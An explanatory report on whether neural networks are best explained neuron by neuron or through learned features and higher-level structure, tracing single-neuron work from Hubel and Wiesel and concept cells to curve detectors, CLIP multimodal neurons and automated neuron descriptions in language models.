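# Neuron-level and higher-level explanations of neural networks

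## What a neuron is, and what counts as a higher-level explanation

A neural network is a program built from simple arithmetic units whose settings, called weights, come from training on data. No programmer writes the rules that a trained network follows, and a large language model has billions of weights, so working out how it reaches a given answer is a research problem. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies this problem, disagree about how large a unit to study. Some explain a network one neuron at a time. Others look for patterns spread over many neurons, describe whole representations, or describe only what the system tends to do.

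For several years, most people who studied language models had given up on single neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a misreading and that a network's own neurons can be understood. His colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire followed in November with measurements on a large open model (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). Critics replied within weeks. The dispute is partly about data, but much of it is about what people mean by "neuron", "concept" and "level".

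### One neuron, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector called the residual stream, a list of several thousand numbers, at each token position. The model is a stack of blocks, and each block adds to the stream twice. First an attention layer brings in information from other positions, then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after a block as the stream before it plus the attention output and the MLP output. Because components can only add to the stream, they remove information by adding the negative of what is there. After the last block, a matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

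Neurons are the hidden units of the MLP layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 14,336 of them in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all. In older designs, each neuron has one input vector and one output vector. It takes the dot product of its input vector with the stream, which is large when the two point the same way. It then applies a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, to get its activation. Finally, it multiplies its output vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream.

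Most recent models use a gated version, and the commonest is SwiGLU. A gated neuron has two vectors on the input side, a gate vector g and an input vector u, and one output vector w. With x for the residual stream, rescaled to a standard size, the formula is:

activation = Swish(g · x) × (u · x)

addition to the residual stream = activation × w

Swish(z) is z / (1 + e^(−z)). It is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is negative, with a minimum of about −0.28. So the gate product mostly determines whether the neuron is active, and the input product determines how strongly and with which sign.

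For example, if the gate product is 3 and the input product is 2, Swish(3) is about 2.86, the activation is about 5.7, and the neuron adds about 5.7 times w. If the input product is −2 instead, the neuron subtracts the same amount. If the gate product is −1 and the input product is −2, Swish(−1) is about −0.27 and the activation is positive again, but only about 0.54.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron whose gate vector detects that a verb should come next, while its input and output vectors both represent the word "review". When a verb is due, the neuron strengthens whichever tendency the residual stream already has, towards "review" or against it. Otherwise it does almost nothing. They compared the input and output vectors of neurons in 12 models and found that neurons in the early-middle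 layers tend to add more of what they detect, while those in later layers tend more towards removing it.

A neuron's output vector w is the same for every text, and only its multiplier changes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations by hand to push its output in a particular direction. On this view, the model already contains hundreds of thousands of steering vectors, each with a built-in condition for when to apply it.

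In this report, a neuron's activation is its value after the nonlinearity (and, in a gated neuron, after the multiplication), before that value scales the neuron's output vector. The output of the whole MLP layer is the sum of thousands of these scaled vectors. It has as many coordinates as the residual stream, and none of those coordinates is a neuron. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons between neurons and their alternatives used this summed output to represent the neurons.

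### Each sign can have its own job

A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector, but a gated neuron can also subtract it, and the texts that make it add may have little in common with those that make it subtract. Researchers call each sign of a neuron's activation a pole. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had a model describe both poles of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron had related poles. Its activation was most negative on passages about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, and most positive on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra".

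*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows a neuron in the same model that promotes the token "John" in two unrelated kinds of prompts: those about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and those that ask who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron does this entirely through its negative pole. Its gate opens only when the input product is negative, so it adds −w, and anyone who looked only at its positive activations would miss this effect.

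Separating a neuron's positive activations from its negative ones can still be too coarse. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, sort activations into the four combinations of gate sign and input sign. They examined a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose output vector points towards the token "again". In 67.7% of cases the gate was positive and the input negative, and the strongest of these came before adverbs like "meanwhile" or "instead". They saw no pattern when both were positive. Both were negative in 17.34% of cases, and in the strongest of these "again" was the correct or a plausible next word, such as after "once". The product of two negatives is positive, so the neuron was promoting "again" in these cases. But these activations are small, because Swish is small when the gate is negative, so a tool that lists only the texts with the largest activations would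 never have shown them.

Which pole counts as positive is a convention, because reversing the signs of both u and w doesn't change what the neuron does.

### Directions, bases and a 45-degree turn

A layer's activations at one token are a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of activations. A single neuron is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. A basis is a set of directions just large enough to describe every point in exactly one way. The neurons form a basis, but so do infinitely many other sets of directions.

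Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to carry two concepts, A and B, each with a strength of zero or more. The obvious scheme gives each concept its own neuron. Another scheme stores

neuron 1 = (A + B)/√2 and neuron 2 = (A − B)/√2.

This is the first scheme rotated by 45 degrees, with a flip. It loses no information, because the sum of the two neurons' activations divided by √2 is A, and their difference divided by √2 is B. But each neuron responds to both concepts, so a researcher who collects the texts that activate neuron 1 will find both A-texts and B-texts, and may conclude that the network is a mess. Since there are two concepts and two neurons, this mixing does not come from superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

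If the layer is purely linear, there is no reason to prefer either scheme. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the general argument that applying any invertible matrix to a representation, and its inverse to the weights that come next, changes the coordinates but not the model's behavior. This is true of the residual stream, which is why few people try to interpret its individual coordinates.

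A nonlinearity on each neuron changes the situation. Here is what ReLU does to the turned scheme:

| A | B | Neurons 1 and 2 before ReLU | Neurons 1 and 2 after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.71, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41, 0 | 1.41, 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.41, −1.41 | 1.41, 0 |

The last two rows have the same output, so later layers receive identical input for "A and B together" and "twice as much B". If each concept had its own neuron and no values were negative, ReLU would have changed nothing. ReLU acts only along the neuron axes, so the computation depends on how the concepts are oriented relative to those axes. A basis that the architecture singles out in this way is called a privileged basis.

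Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which invertible transformations before the nonlinearity have an equivalent after it, so that later weights could undo them. For ReLU, the only ones are those that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. They also transformed one layer of a small image classifier, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than random reorderings with rescaling. In a larger image model, neurons' usual advantage in interpretability over random mixtures of neurons disappeared when the activation function was removed. This second result is more interesting here because it ties the interpretability of neurons to the activation function, which is also what makes their axes special.

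None of this proves that a trained network puts one concept on each axis. Elhage and colleagues say that a privileged basis encourages concepts to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. Comparisons between networks give mixed evidence. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the neuron axes of separately trained networks align better than chance, across different architectures and training sets, which we would not expect if the choice of axes were arbitrary. But when Godfrey and colleagues joined the front half of one network to the back half of another, reordering and rescaling the neurons worked clearly less well than an unrestricted linear map, so the two sets of neurons were not the same set in a different order. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) concludes that the basis matters but that no single basis is necessary for a given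 accuracy.

### Testing what a unit does

A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is polysemantic. The word "apparently" is doing real work in that definition, since someone has to decide what counts as related. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, counts five tests that researchers use for the opposite property, having a single meaning:

- the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs
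- it reliably detects one concept
- a short description covers its behaviour
- it plays one causal role
- it does not split into smaller parts

A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another. The "John" neuron seems to do badly on the first test because it fires on both hacking tools and the Gospels, but it seems to do well on the fourth because it adds the same name in both cases.

Researchers use ablation to test a neuron's causal role, which can't be settled by collecting the texts that activate it. They replace the neuron's activation with zero, or with its average over many texts, and see how the output changes. Using zero is simpler, but it can put the network into a state that it never enters in normal use. The output may then get worse more because the state is unusual than because the neuron's contribution is missing.

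Ablation also underlies the idea of a circuit, a small set of units and connections that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour. Take the choice between "are" and "is" after "The parents", one of the tasks that Arora and colleagues use. Their measure is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a proposed circuit they set every unit outside it to its average and compute

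faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of the full model − score with everything ablated).

If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0 and the circuit alone 3.6, faithfulness is 0.9. Researchers then ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the model. If the score stays high, the circuit is missing other units that can do the same job. The units in a circuit don't have to be neurons, and the same arithmetic works for other kinds of units.

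### Three things people call higher-level

"Higher-level" is a loose term in this literature, and people on the same side of an argument can mean different things by it.

By higher-level explanations, researchers often mean explanations in terms of learned features. They train a second model, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active items in a large dictionary, and then interpret the items, each of which is a direction across many neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) give the motive in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*: neurons are polysemantic, and dictionary learning expands them into components that are less so. "Higher" is a slightly odd word for this, because the method still breaks the network into small pieces, and the dictionary usually has more items than the layer has neurons.

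Whole-representation structure is the arrangement of many points or directions relative to each other. It includes which inputs a network treats as similar and whether the months of the year lie in a circle. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that the arrangement of features seems to reflect meaning and function, and that a list of separate features leaves it out. The 45-degree turn preserves every distance and angle, so a description of the geometry still holds, but a neuron-level description of what each neuron responds to has to be redone.

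People also use the term for algorithms and for behavioural dispositions, though these are different kinds of explanation. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) by a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only afterwards. This explanation describes steps inside the network, so one could test it by intervening on those steps. Sharkey and colleagues also mention image models that recognise elephants more by their hide than by their shape. Knowing this disposition lets one predict which pictures will fool the model, but it doesn't describe the mechanism behind it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, would count only the first kind as mechanistic, because their definition requires falsifiable claims and causal mechanisms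 that are actually in the model.

### The level the system itself uses

Nearly everyone in this dispute wants to explain a network at its own level rather than one the researcher has imposed. "Its own level" can mean at least three things.

The most literal reading is that the system's own level consists of the parts the architecture provides. The network computes with neurons, so one should explain the neurons. Tigges and colleagues have this in mind when they propose to study a model "on its own terms rather than through a learned proxy". This reading has the advantage that finding the units requires no training and adds no approximation error between the explanation and the network. Its weakness is that a part, such as a single transistor in a laptop, can be real without being a useful unit of explanation.

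On another reading, the level is the set of variables that carry the computation, wherever they are in the network. Sharkey and colleagues write of carving a network "at its joints", and they doubt that neurons, attention heads or layers are the joints. On this view, researchers find the right variables by changing a proposed variable and checking whether the rest of the network responds as the explanation predicts. Causal abstraction is the formal version of this idea. Which variables are right depends on what later layers do. In the earlier example, two neurons hold (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2. If the next layer recombines them to get A and B separately, then A and B are the variables and the neurons only encode them. But if the next layer uses only the sum of A and B, then neuron 1 is itself the variable, and the researcher who called it a mixture was using the wrong concepts.

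The last reading, which is the loosest, takes the system's level to be whatever description best predicts what the system will do. Sharkey and colleagues come close to it when they define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Someone who drops mechanisms from that definition can hold that a one-line description of a model's tendencies is a better account of the model than a map of its circuits if it predicts more, and that how the network stores those tendencies makes no difference.

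## The case for reading single neurons, from neuroscience to language models

The oldest reading of a system's "own level" is the literal one, in which the level is the system's physical parts. Neuroscientists were explaining brains cell by cell long before any artificial network was worth studying this way, and most of the hopes and worries about neurons in language models have a precedent in their work.

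### Recording from one cell

In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel lowered fine electrodes into the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats and projected patterns onto a screen. Spots of light had little effect on the cells. Their breakthrough came partly by luck, when a cell fired rapidly in response to the moving shadow of a glass slide's edge. *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959) described cells that each responded to a bar or edge at a particular angle in a small part of the visual field. A bar turned 90 degrees from that angle usually produced no response.

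In a longer paper in 1962, they guessed that a cortical cell responds best to a line because it receives input from several cells at an earlier stage, which respond to spots that lie along that line. Interpretability researchers would now call this a circuit hypothesis, because it describes both what a unit detects and how its inputs make that possible.

Horace Barlow turned findings like these into a general theory in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972). He put it as five claims, which he called dogmas. In paraphrase:

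1. To understand what a nervous system does, one has to look at how individual cells interact, not at anything larger or smaller.
2. The sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible.
3. Experience and development match each neuron's trigger feature, the pattern that makes it fire, to patterns that recur in what the animal senses.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which stands for something about as complex as what a word stands for.
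5. A high firing rate in such a neuron means high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

This is the neuron doctrine, and a person can accept some of its claims without the others. For example, somebody could agree that cells are the right level and still expect most of them to stand for things that no word describes. Barlow thought a whole scene took more than one cell, and he imagined something like a college of cardinals, in which only a few of the many members speak at once. His dogma about using few active neurons also influenced later work on sparse coding, which in turn led to the sparse autoencoder, so both sides of the present dispute can trace ideas to Barlow.

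In the extreme version of the doctrine, a "gnostic" or grandmother cell fires only for one specific concept, such as one's grandmother. Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that expecting a one-to-one match between a network's neurons and concepts relies on the same assumption, which is not guaranteed to hold.

The most famous candidates for such cells come from recordings in humans. In *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The patients looked at pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. One unit in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to other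 faces. It did not respond to pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt. Another unit responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her masked as Catwoman, and the written words "Halle Berry", so it wasn't tracking a visual pattern. Neuroscientists now call such neurons concept cells.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues denied that they had found one cell per concept. Some of their units responded to more than one person or object. Their best argument was that if each cell responded to exactly one thing, they would have had almost no chance of finding it with the hundred or so pictures they could show in a recording session. That they did find such pictures suggests that each cell also responds to things they never showed. Waydo and colleagues worked through the probabilities in 2006 and estimated that a typical cell of this kind responds to dozens of different things. So the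 Aniston cells are good evidence that a single neuron can track a person across photographs, drawings and text, but not that it responds only to that person.

### Neurons in image networks

Artificial networks remove most of the practical obstacles to studying single neurons. A neuroscientist records from a few hundred cells out of billions, and only for as long as the patient can tolerate it. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) note in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that researchers can easily observe every unit in an artificial network, run any input through it and change anything inside it.

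The first result to reach the newspapers was a neuron that responded to cat faces. In *Building High-Level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained a nine-layer network to reconstruct 10 million unlabeled still frames from YouTube videos. They then searched it for the neuron that best separated human faces from other images, and the best one was 81.7% accurate. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple templates cut from the training images scored 74%. Other neurons separated human bodies (76.7%) and cat faces (74.8%) from other images. These accuracies are modest, and picking the best neuron out of many inflates them, though the templates had the same advantage. But when the researchers retrained the network on frames without faces, the best face neuron scored only 72.5%, which shows that the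 original network had learned about faces from seeing them.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) gave researchers a way to see which part of a picture a neuron was responding to. Convolutional networks apply the same small detector at every position in an image, and researchers usually treat one such detector as one neuron. Zeiler and Fergus traced strong activations back through the layers to the pixels that had caused them. Early layers responded to edges and corners, and later ones to textures and then to things like dog faces. The pictures that most activated one fifth-layer neuron seemed to have nothing in common, but tracing its activations back to the pixels showed that it was responding to the grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus also used the method to find flaws in the first layers of the leading image classifier of the time and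 improved its accuracy by fixing them, which is still one of the more practical results of studying neurons.

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) then turned to text. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, they trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. One unit switched on at an opening quotation mark and stayed on until the closing one. Another started high at the beginning of each line and declined steadily, which would help the network predict where the line would end. Others tracked the depth of nested code or the inside of comments. The researchers chose these examples because they were readable, and many other units were not. Two developments in 2017 raised the same hopes of understanding networks through single units. One was a "sentiment neuron" in a model of product reviews, and the other was Network Dissection,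 an automatic method for matching units to labelled visual concepts.

### Optimising an image for one neuron

The inputs that activate a neuron most may not reveal which feature it detects. If they all show dogs on lawns, the neuron may be detecting dogs, lawns or both. Feature visualization tries to separate the features that cause the activation from those that merely appear alongside them, by building an image from scratch to activate the neuron.

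The researcher starts with random noise and runs it through the network, whose weights stay fixed. Let a(x) be the neuron's activation on image x. The same calculus that tells a training program how each weight affects the error can show how each pixel affects a(x). This list of effects is the gradient, ∇a(x). The researcher then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation:

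new x = x + η ∇a(x)

where η is a small step size, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

Erhan and colleagues proposed optimising an image to activate a chosen neuron in 2009, but on large networks the basic method tends to produce unrecognisable, noise-like patterns that still activate the neuron strongly. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) compared three remedies: penalising fine-grained noise; shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up; and pushing the image towards the statistics of real photographs. They also generated several images at once and rewarded them for differing from each other, because a single image may show only one of the things that activate a neuron.

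The optimised images produced by feature visualization are striking, and for some years the field was best known for them. They do help people predict what activates a neuron, but in a 2021 experiment, photographs helped more. Borowski and colleagues showed people either optimised images or strongly activating photographs for a neuron, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. People got 82% right with the optimised images and 92% right with the photographs, where guessing would give 50%.

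### Curve detectors and multimodal neurons

The most thorough early study of particular neurons concerned curves. InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, has a group of ten neurons in one of its earlier layers that seem to respond to curved lines, each at its own orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues examined them in *Curve Detectors* (2020) and *Curve Circuits* (2021). They didn't rely on one kind of evidence:

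- Optimised images for these neurons showed curves.
- They sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated one of the neurons. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves, and weaker ones included more near-misses such as straight edges.
- They drew artificial curves and varied the angle and radius. Each neuron's response peaked at its own angle and fell off on either side.
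- They rotated photographs that activated one of the neurons. As the curve turned, that neuron's activation faded and the next one's rose.
- They read the weights. Each neuron receives positive input from earlier line and curve detectors that fit its curve, and negative input from those at conflicting angles.
- They wrote a set of weights by hand to implement the algorithm they thought they had found, and put it into the network in place of the original neurons. It recovered part of the accuracy that the network had lost without them.

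The handwritten replacement is the most impressive of these tests because it is hard to build a working substitute for a part one has misunderstood, whereas a researcher can look at photographs and be wrong about what they share. Researchers could also inspect the network's wiring directly, and it looked much like the wiring that Hubel and Wiesel could only guess lay behind their line detectors.

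Still, this detailed work covered about ten neurons with an unusually simple function. Cammarata later recalled that the team had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the same network.

The closest artificial counterpart to the Halle Berry cell came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) found a neuron that responds to photographs of spiders, to the written word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Other neurons respond to particular public figures, emotions or regions of the world. The researchers also sorted images by how strongly each activated a neuron that appeared to detect Donald Trump. Nearly all the images at the top showed Trump, and those lower down included associated politicians and political symbols.

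These neurons also explain why a written label can make CLIP misclassify an object. The same neurons respond to a thing and to its written name, so when the researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. This supports the neuron-level description, which led the researchers to an error they would probably not have looked for otherwise.

### Neurons as memories

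Single neurons are harder to interpret in language models than in vision, because researchers can't look for visual features such as edges in text. But language models also offer a new way to interpret neurons, since a neuron's output can sometimes be read as words.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each neuron in an MLP layer works like an entry in a memory. Its input vector is a key, and its output vector is the value stored under that key. For a layer without gates, with residual stream x, keys k and values v, the output is

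MLP(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₙ) vₙ

where f is the nonlinearity. A context that matches a key retrieves the corresponding value, in proportion to how well it matches. Apart from the missing constant terms, this is the familiar sum of scaled output vectors under new names, so the equation itself couldn't be wrong. The empirical claim is that the keys match recognisable patterns in text and the values favour words that tend to follow.

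To test this, they took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, sampled ten neurons from each layer, and gave human annotators the 25 text openings that activated each neuron most. The annotators found at least one repeated pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the first layer were shallow, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes", while those in the last layer included topics such as television shows. To test the values, they converted each output vector into a ranking of next words and checked whether the top word was the one that followed the neuron's most activating text. This almost never happened up to about layer 10, but in the upper layers it happened about 3.5% of the time, compared with the 0.0004% expected by chance.

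The figure of 3.6 patterns is cited both for and against reading single neurons. Supporters point out that every neuron had a pattern, and critics point out that most had several. Geva and colleagues also found that in at least 68% of cases a layer's overall prediction differed from the top word of every individual neuron in it. So even if each memory is readable, the layer's prediction usually comes from adding up many of them.

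### Neurons that appear twice

There would be little reason to learn a neuron's role if it were an accident of one training run. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether neurons recur across runs, using five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through all five and, for each neuron in one copy, looked for the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated with it most.

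With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match will look fairly good by chance. So they repeated the search after mixing the neurons of each layer with a random matrix, which approximately rotates the axes. They then computed

excess correlation = average best match among real neurons − average best match among mixed ones.

If the neuron axes were no different from other directions, the excess would be around zero. They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that there is no principled threshold. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed. In GPT-2 small, 4.16% did, which surprised them.

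The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Some activated on one letter of the alphabet and on words beginning with it. One activated when the previous token contained a comma, and another in medical texts. Before the nonlinearity, the universal neurons' values were mostly negative with rare, large positive peaks, as one would expect of a detector for something uncommon. The values of the other neurons looked more like a bell curve.

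Gurnee and colleagues also used the weights to sort neurons by their effect on the rest of the model. One neuron makes every number between 1700 and 2050 less likely as the next token. A few others change how spread out the model's predictions are but barely favour any particular word. Some control how much an attention head attends to the first token, which in practice turns the head on or off.

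This result supports the neuron view for only a small minority of neurons. At least 95% of neurons failed the test, even though the models had identical architecture and data, so a catalogue of neurons made for one model will mostly not transfer to the next. A neuron that fails might still be readable, because another copy of the model could divide the same work differently.

### Explain, simulate, score

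People can annotate 160 neurons by hand, but not hundreds of thousands. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) therefore used GPT-4 to annotate all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The method has three steps.

In the **explain** step, they run text through GPT-2 XL and record each neuron's activation on every token. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the text consists of 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, and they select the five with the highest activation for each neuron. GPT-4 receives these five as a list of tokens with their activations and writes a short description.

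GPT-4 then simulates the neuron. It gets only the description and a new excerpt, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.

The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. For example, a neuron's real activations on the five words "She moved to Paris yesterday" might be 0, 0, 0, 8 and 2. Given the description "names of cities", the simulator might predict 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0, which scores 0.97. Given "travel", it might predict 0, 6, 2, 8 and 0, which scores 0.64.

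A high correlation doesn't prove that the description captures what matters to the model. Bills and colleagues had a stricter test for that, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) set out in *Automated Interpretability*. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones, lets the model run, and measures how far its next-token predictions move. It then does the same with the neuron's average activation. With D for the average size of the shift,

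ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average).

A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. Because this score takes a lot of compute to calculate, Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

The results were discouraging, with an average score of about 0.15. Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, had a description that accounted for more than half of the variance in their activations. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 but said that most of these were "not very interesting". Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when the team tried the method on larger models.

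The low scores were partly due to the method, since GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than humans did and better describers got better scores. Lee and colleagues changed the prompt format, replacing the long list of tokens and numbers with plain text and a list of the most activating words. This raised GPT-3.5's average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 and used less than half as many tokens. But GPT-4's score stayed at about 0.12, so the prompt format can't have been the main problem.

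Another experiment by Bills and colleagues suggests that the neurons themselves are hard to describe. In one layer, they searched for directions that GPT-4 could describe well, adjusting each direction to fit the simulator's predictions. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because they optimised the directions to be describable, regardless of whether the model uses them. But it does show that GPT-4 could score well when it had something easy to describe.

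In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues checked whether a neuron activated on all and only the texts its description covered, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled the concept. They found that even the top-scoring 0.6% of neurons were far from faithfully explained.

### Better describers

In 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit lab, described both poles of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They kept the three steps but redesigned each one. They marked the activating words within the text, as Lee and colleagues had suggested, and had the explainer write many candidate descriptions instead of one. For one neuron, candidates about "technical" words and official documents scored close to zero, one about capital letters scored 0.28, and one that listed fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB"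 scored 0.86. A method that generated only one description would probably have classed this neuron as uninterpretable.

Scoring 25 candidates for each pole with a large general-purpose simulator would have been far too slow, so they trained a small model to predict activations directly. They also trained the explainer on its own best descriptions. The whole database cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

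On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for those of a human expert who could revise each description after seeing its score. In most layers, the most common scores were around 0.5 or higher, whereas Bills and colleagues had mostly found scores near zero.

The scores depend on the simulator as well as the descriptions, so they don't show that neurons became four times as readable in 18 months. When Choi and colleagues scored the same 100 neurons with an ordinary language model as the simulator, the averages fell to 0.38 for the machine's descriptions and 0.34 for the human's. They warn that a trained simulator can learn links between wording and activations that no human reader would see. They also scored each description on the 20 texts with the strongest activations and only five random ones, so the scores are weak evidence about the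 rest of a neuron's range. EleutherAI, another non-profit group, has criticised this style of scoring for favouring descriptions that are too broad. Random text seldom comes close to the neuron's topic, so a description that covers too much rarely loses points. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that requiring a single description produces vague generalisations when a neuron has several distinct patterns.

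By November 2026, agents that ran their own experiments were writing the descriptions. Tigges and colleagues report that a judge model with only the agents' description could tell texts that activate a neuron from random texts 95% of the time, though random texts make this an easy test. In a harder test, similar to the ablation score, they removed a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a method could repair. The result covers only strong activations, but it suggests that the descriptions capture something the model depends on.

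### The argument in 2026

People who now defend reading single neurons rely on more than description scores. Cammarata, who worked on the curve detectors, the CLIP neurons and the GPT-4 describer, writes that "a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks". Cammarata distinguishes two ways to do interpretability. One is to study the network directly by looking at its neurons and circuits, forming explanations, and testing them with experiments. The other is to start from a list of features the network might contain and design ever more sophisticated ways to extract them, which tends to neglect the original network. Cammarata thinks the field took the second route only because the network looked like a tangled knot.

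The practical complaint about learned features is that "we first need to transform the model before normal science can begin", as Tigges and colleagues put it. Neurons, in the words of Shone and Dunlap, "need no additional training or labels". That is true of finding neurons, but interpreting them can still take extra work. Choi and colleagues trained two extra models to describe neurons, and Tigges and colleagues used a team of agents. A bad description of a neuron can be replaced with a better one, but if a sparse autoencoder misses part of the computation, better descriptions of its features won't recover it. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be as compact as circuits made of learned features, which removes one reason for accepting that risk.

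Neurons also keep the same index when a model is trained further. The neuron that promotes "John" is number 2,760 in layer 28 of its model, and it can be compared with the neuron in that position after further training. Shone and Dunlap look for hidden behaviour by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. A dictionary of learned features may not allow this comparison, because it may fit the changed model badly, and a newly trained dictionary may split the model's activity into different features. Neurons have this advantage only between versions of the same model, since Gurnee and colleagues found so few matches between models trained separately.

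A neuron can change what it detects during training, even though its position in the network stays fixed. Cammarata followed one neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who examined this neuron only at the end of training might well call it a mixture of unrelated things.

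## The case for learned features spread across neurons

The alternative to Cammarata's approach is to accept that many neurons mix several concepts, and to look for the network's concepts in patterns of activity across many neurons. This idea was influential well before anyone tried to interpret a language model, and the early arguments for it were about efficiency, not interpretability.

### What a pattern can do that one unit can't

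In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) compared local representations, in which each thing has its own unit in the network, with distributed representations, in which each thing is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. They granted that local representations are easier to understand and to build by hand, but objected that local representations waste units.

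Ten on-off units can represent ten things if each unit stands for one thing. If each thing is instead represented by a pattern of exactly three active units, they can represent 120. Each unit is active in 36 of these patterns, so a researcher who recorded from one unit would find it responding to 36 different things, which might have nothing in common.

However, the network can't represent many things at once this way. If units 1 to 6 are all on, the two things present could be 1-2-3 and 4-5-6, 1-2-4 and 3-5-6, or any of eight other pairs. So a code like this works only when few things are present at a time, a condition called sparsity.

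Hinton and colleagues found the same trade-off for continuous quantities such as the position of a dot. Suppose each unit responds to anything within a certain radius of its own centre, and these regions overlap. One might expect larger regions to make the code vaguer, but the accuracy is proportional to

n × r^(k − 1)

where n is the number of units, r is the radius and k is the number of quantities to encode. With six quantities, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate, because more units respond to each input and their combination narrows it down. This also breaks down when too many inputs crowd into the same regions.

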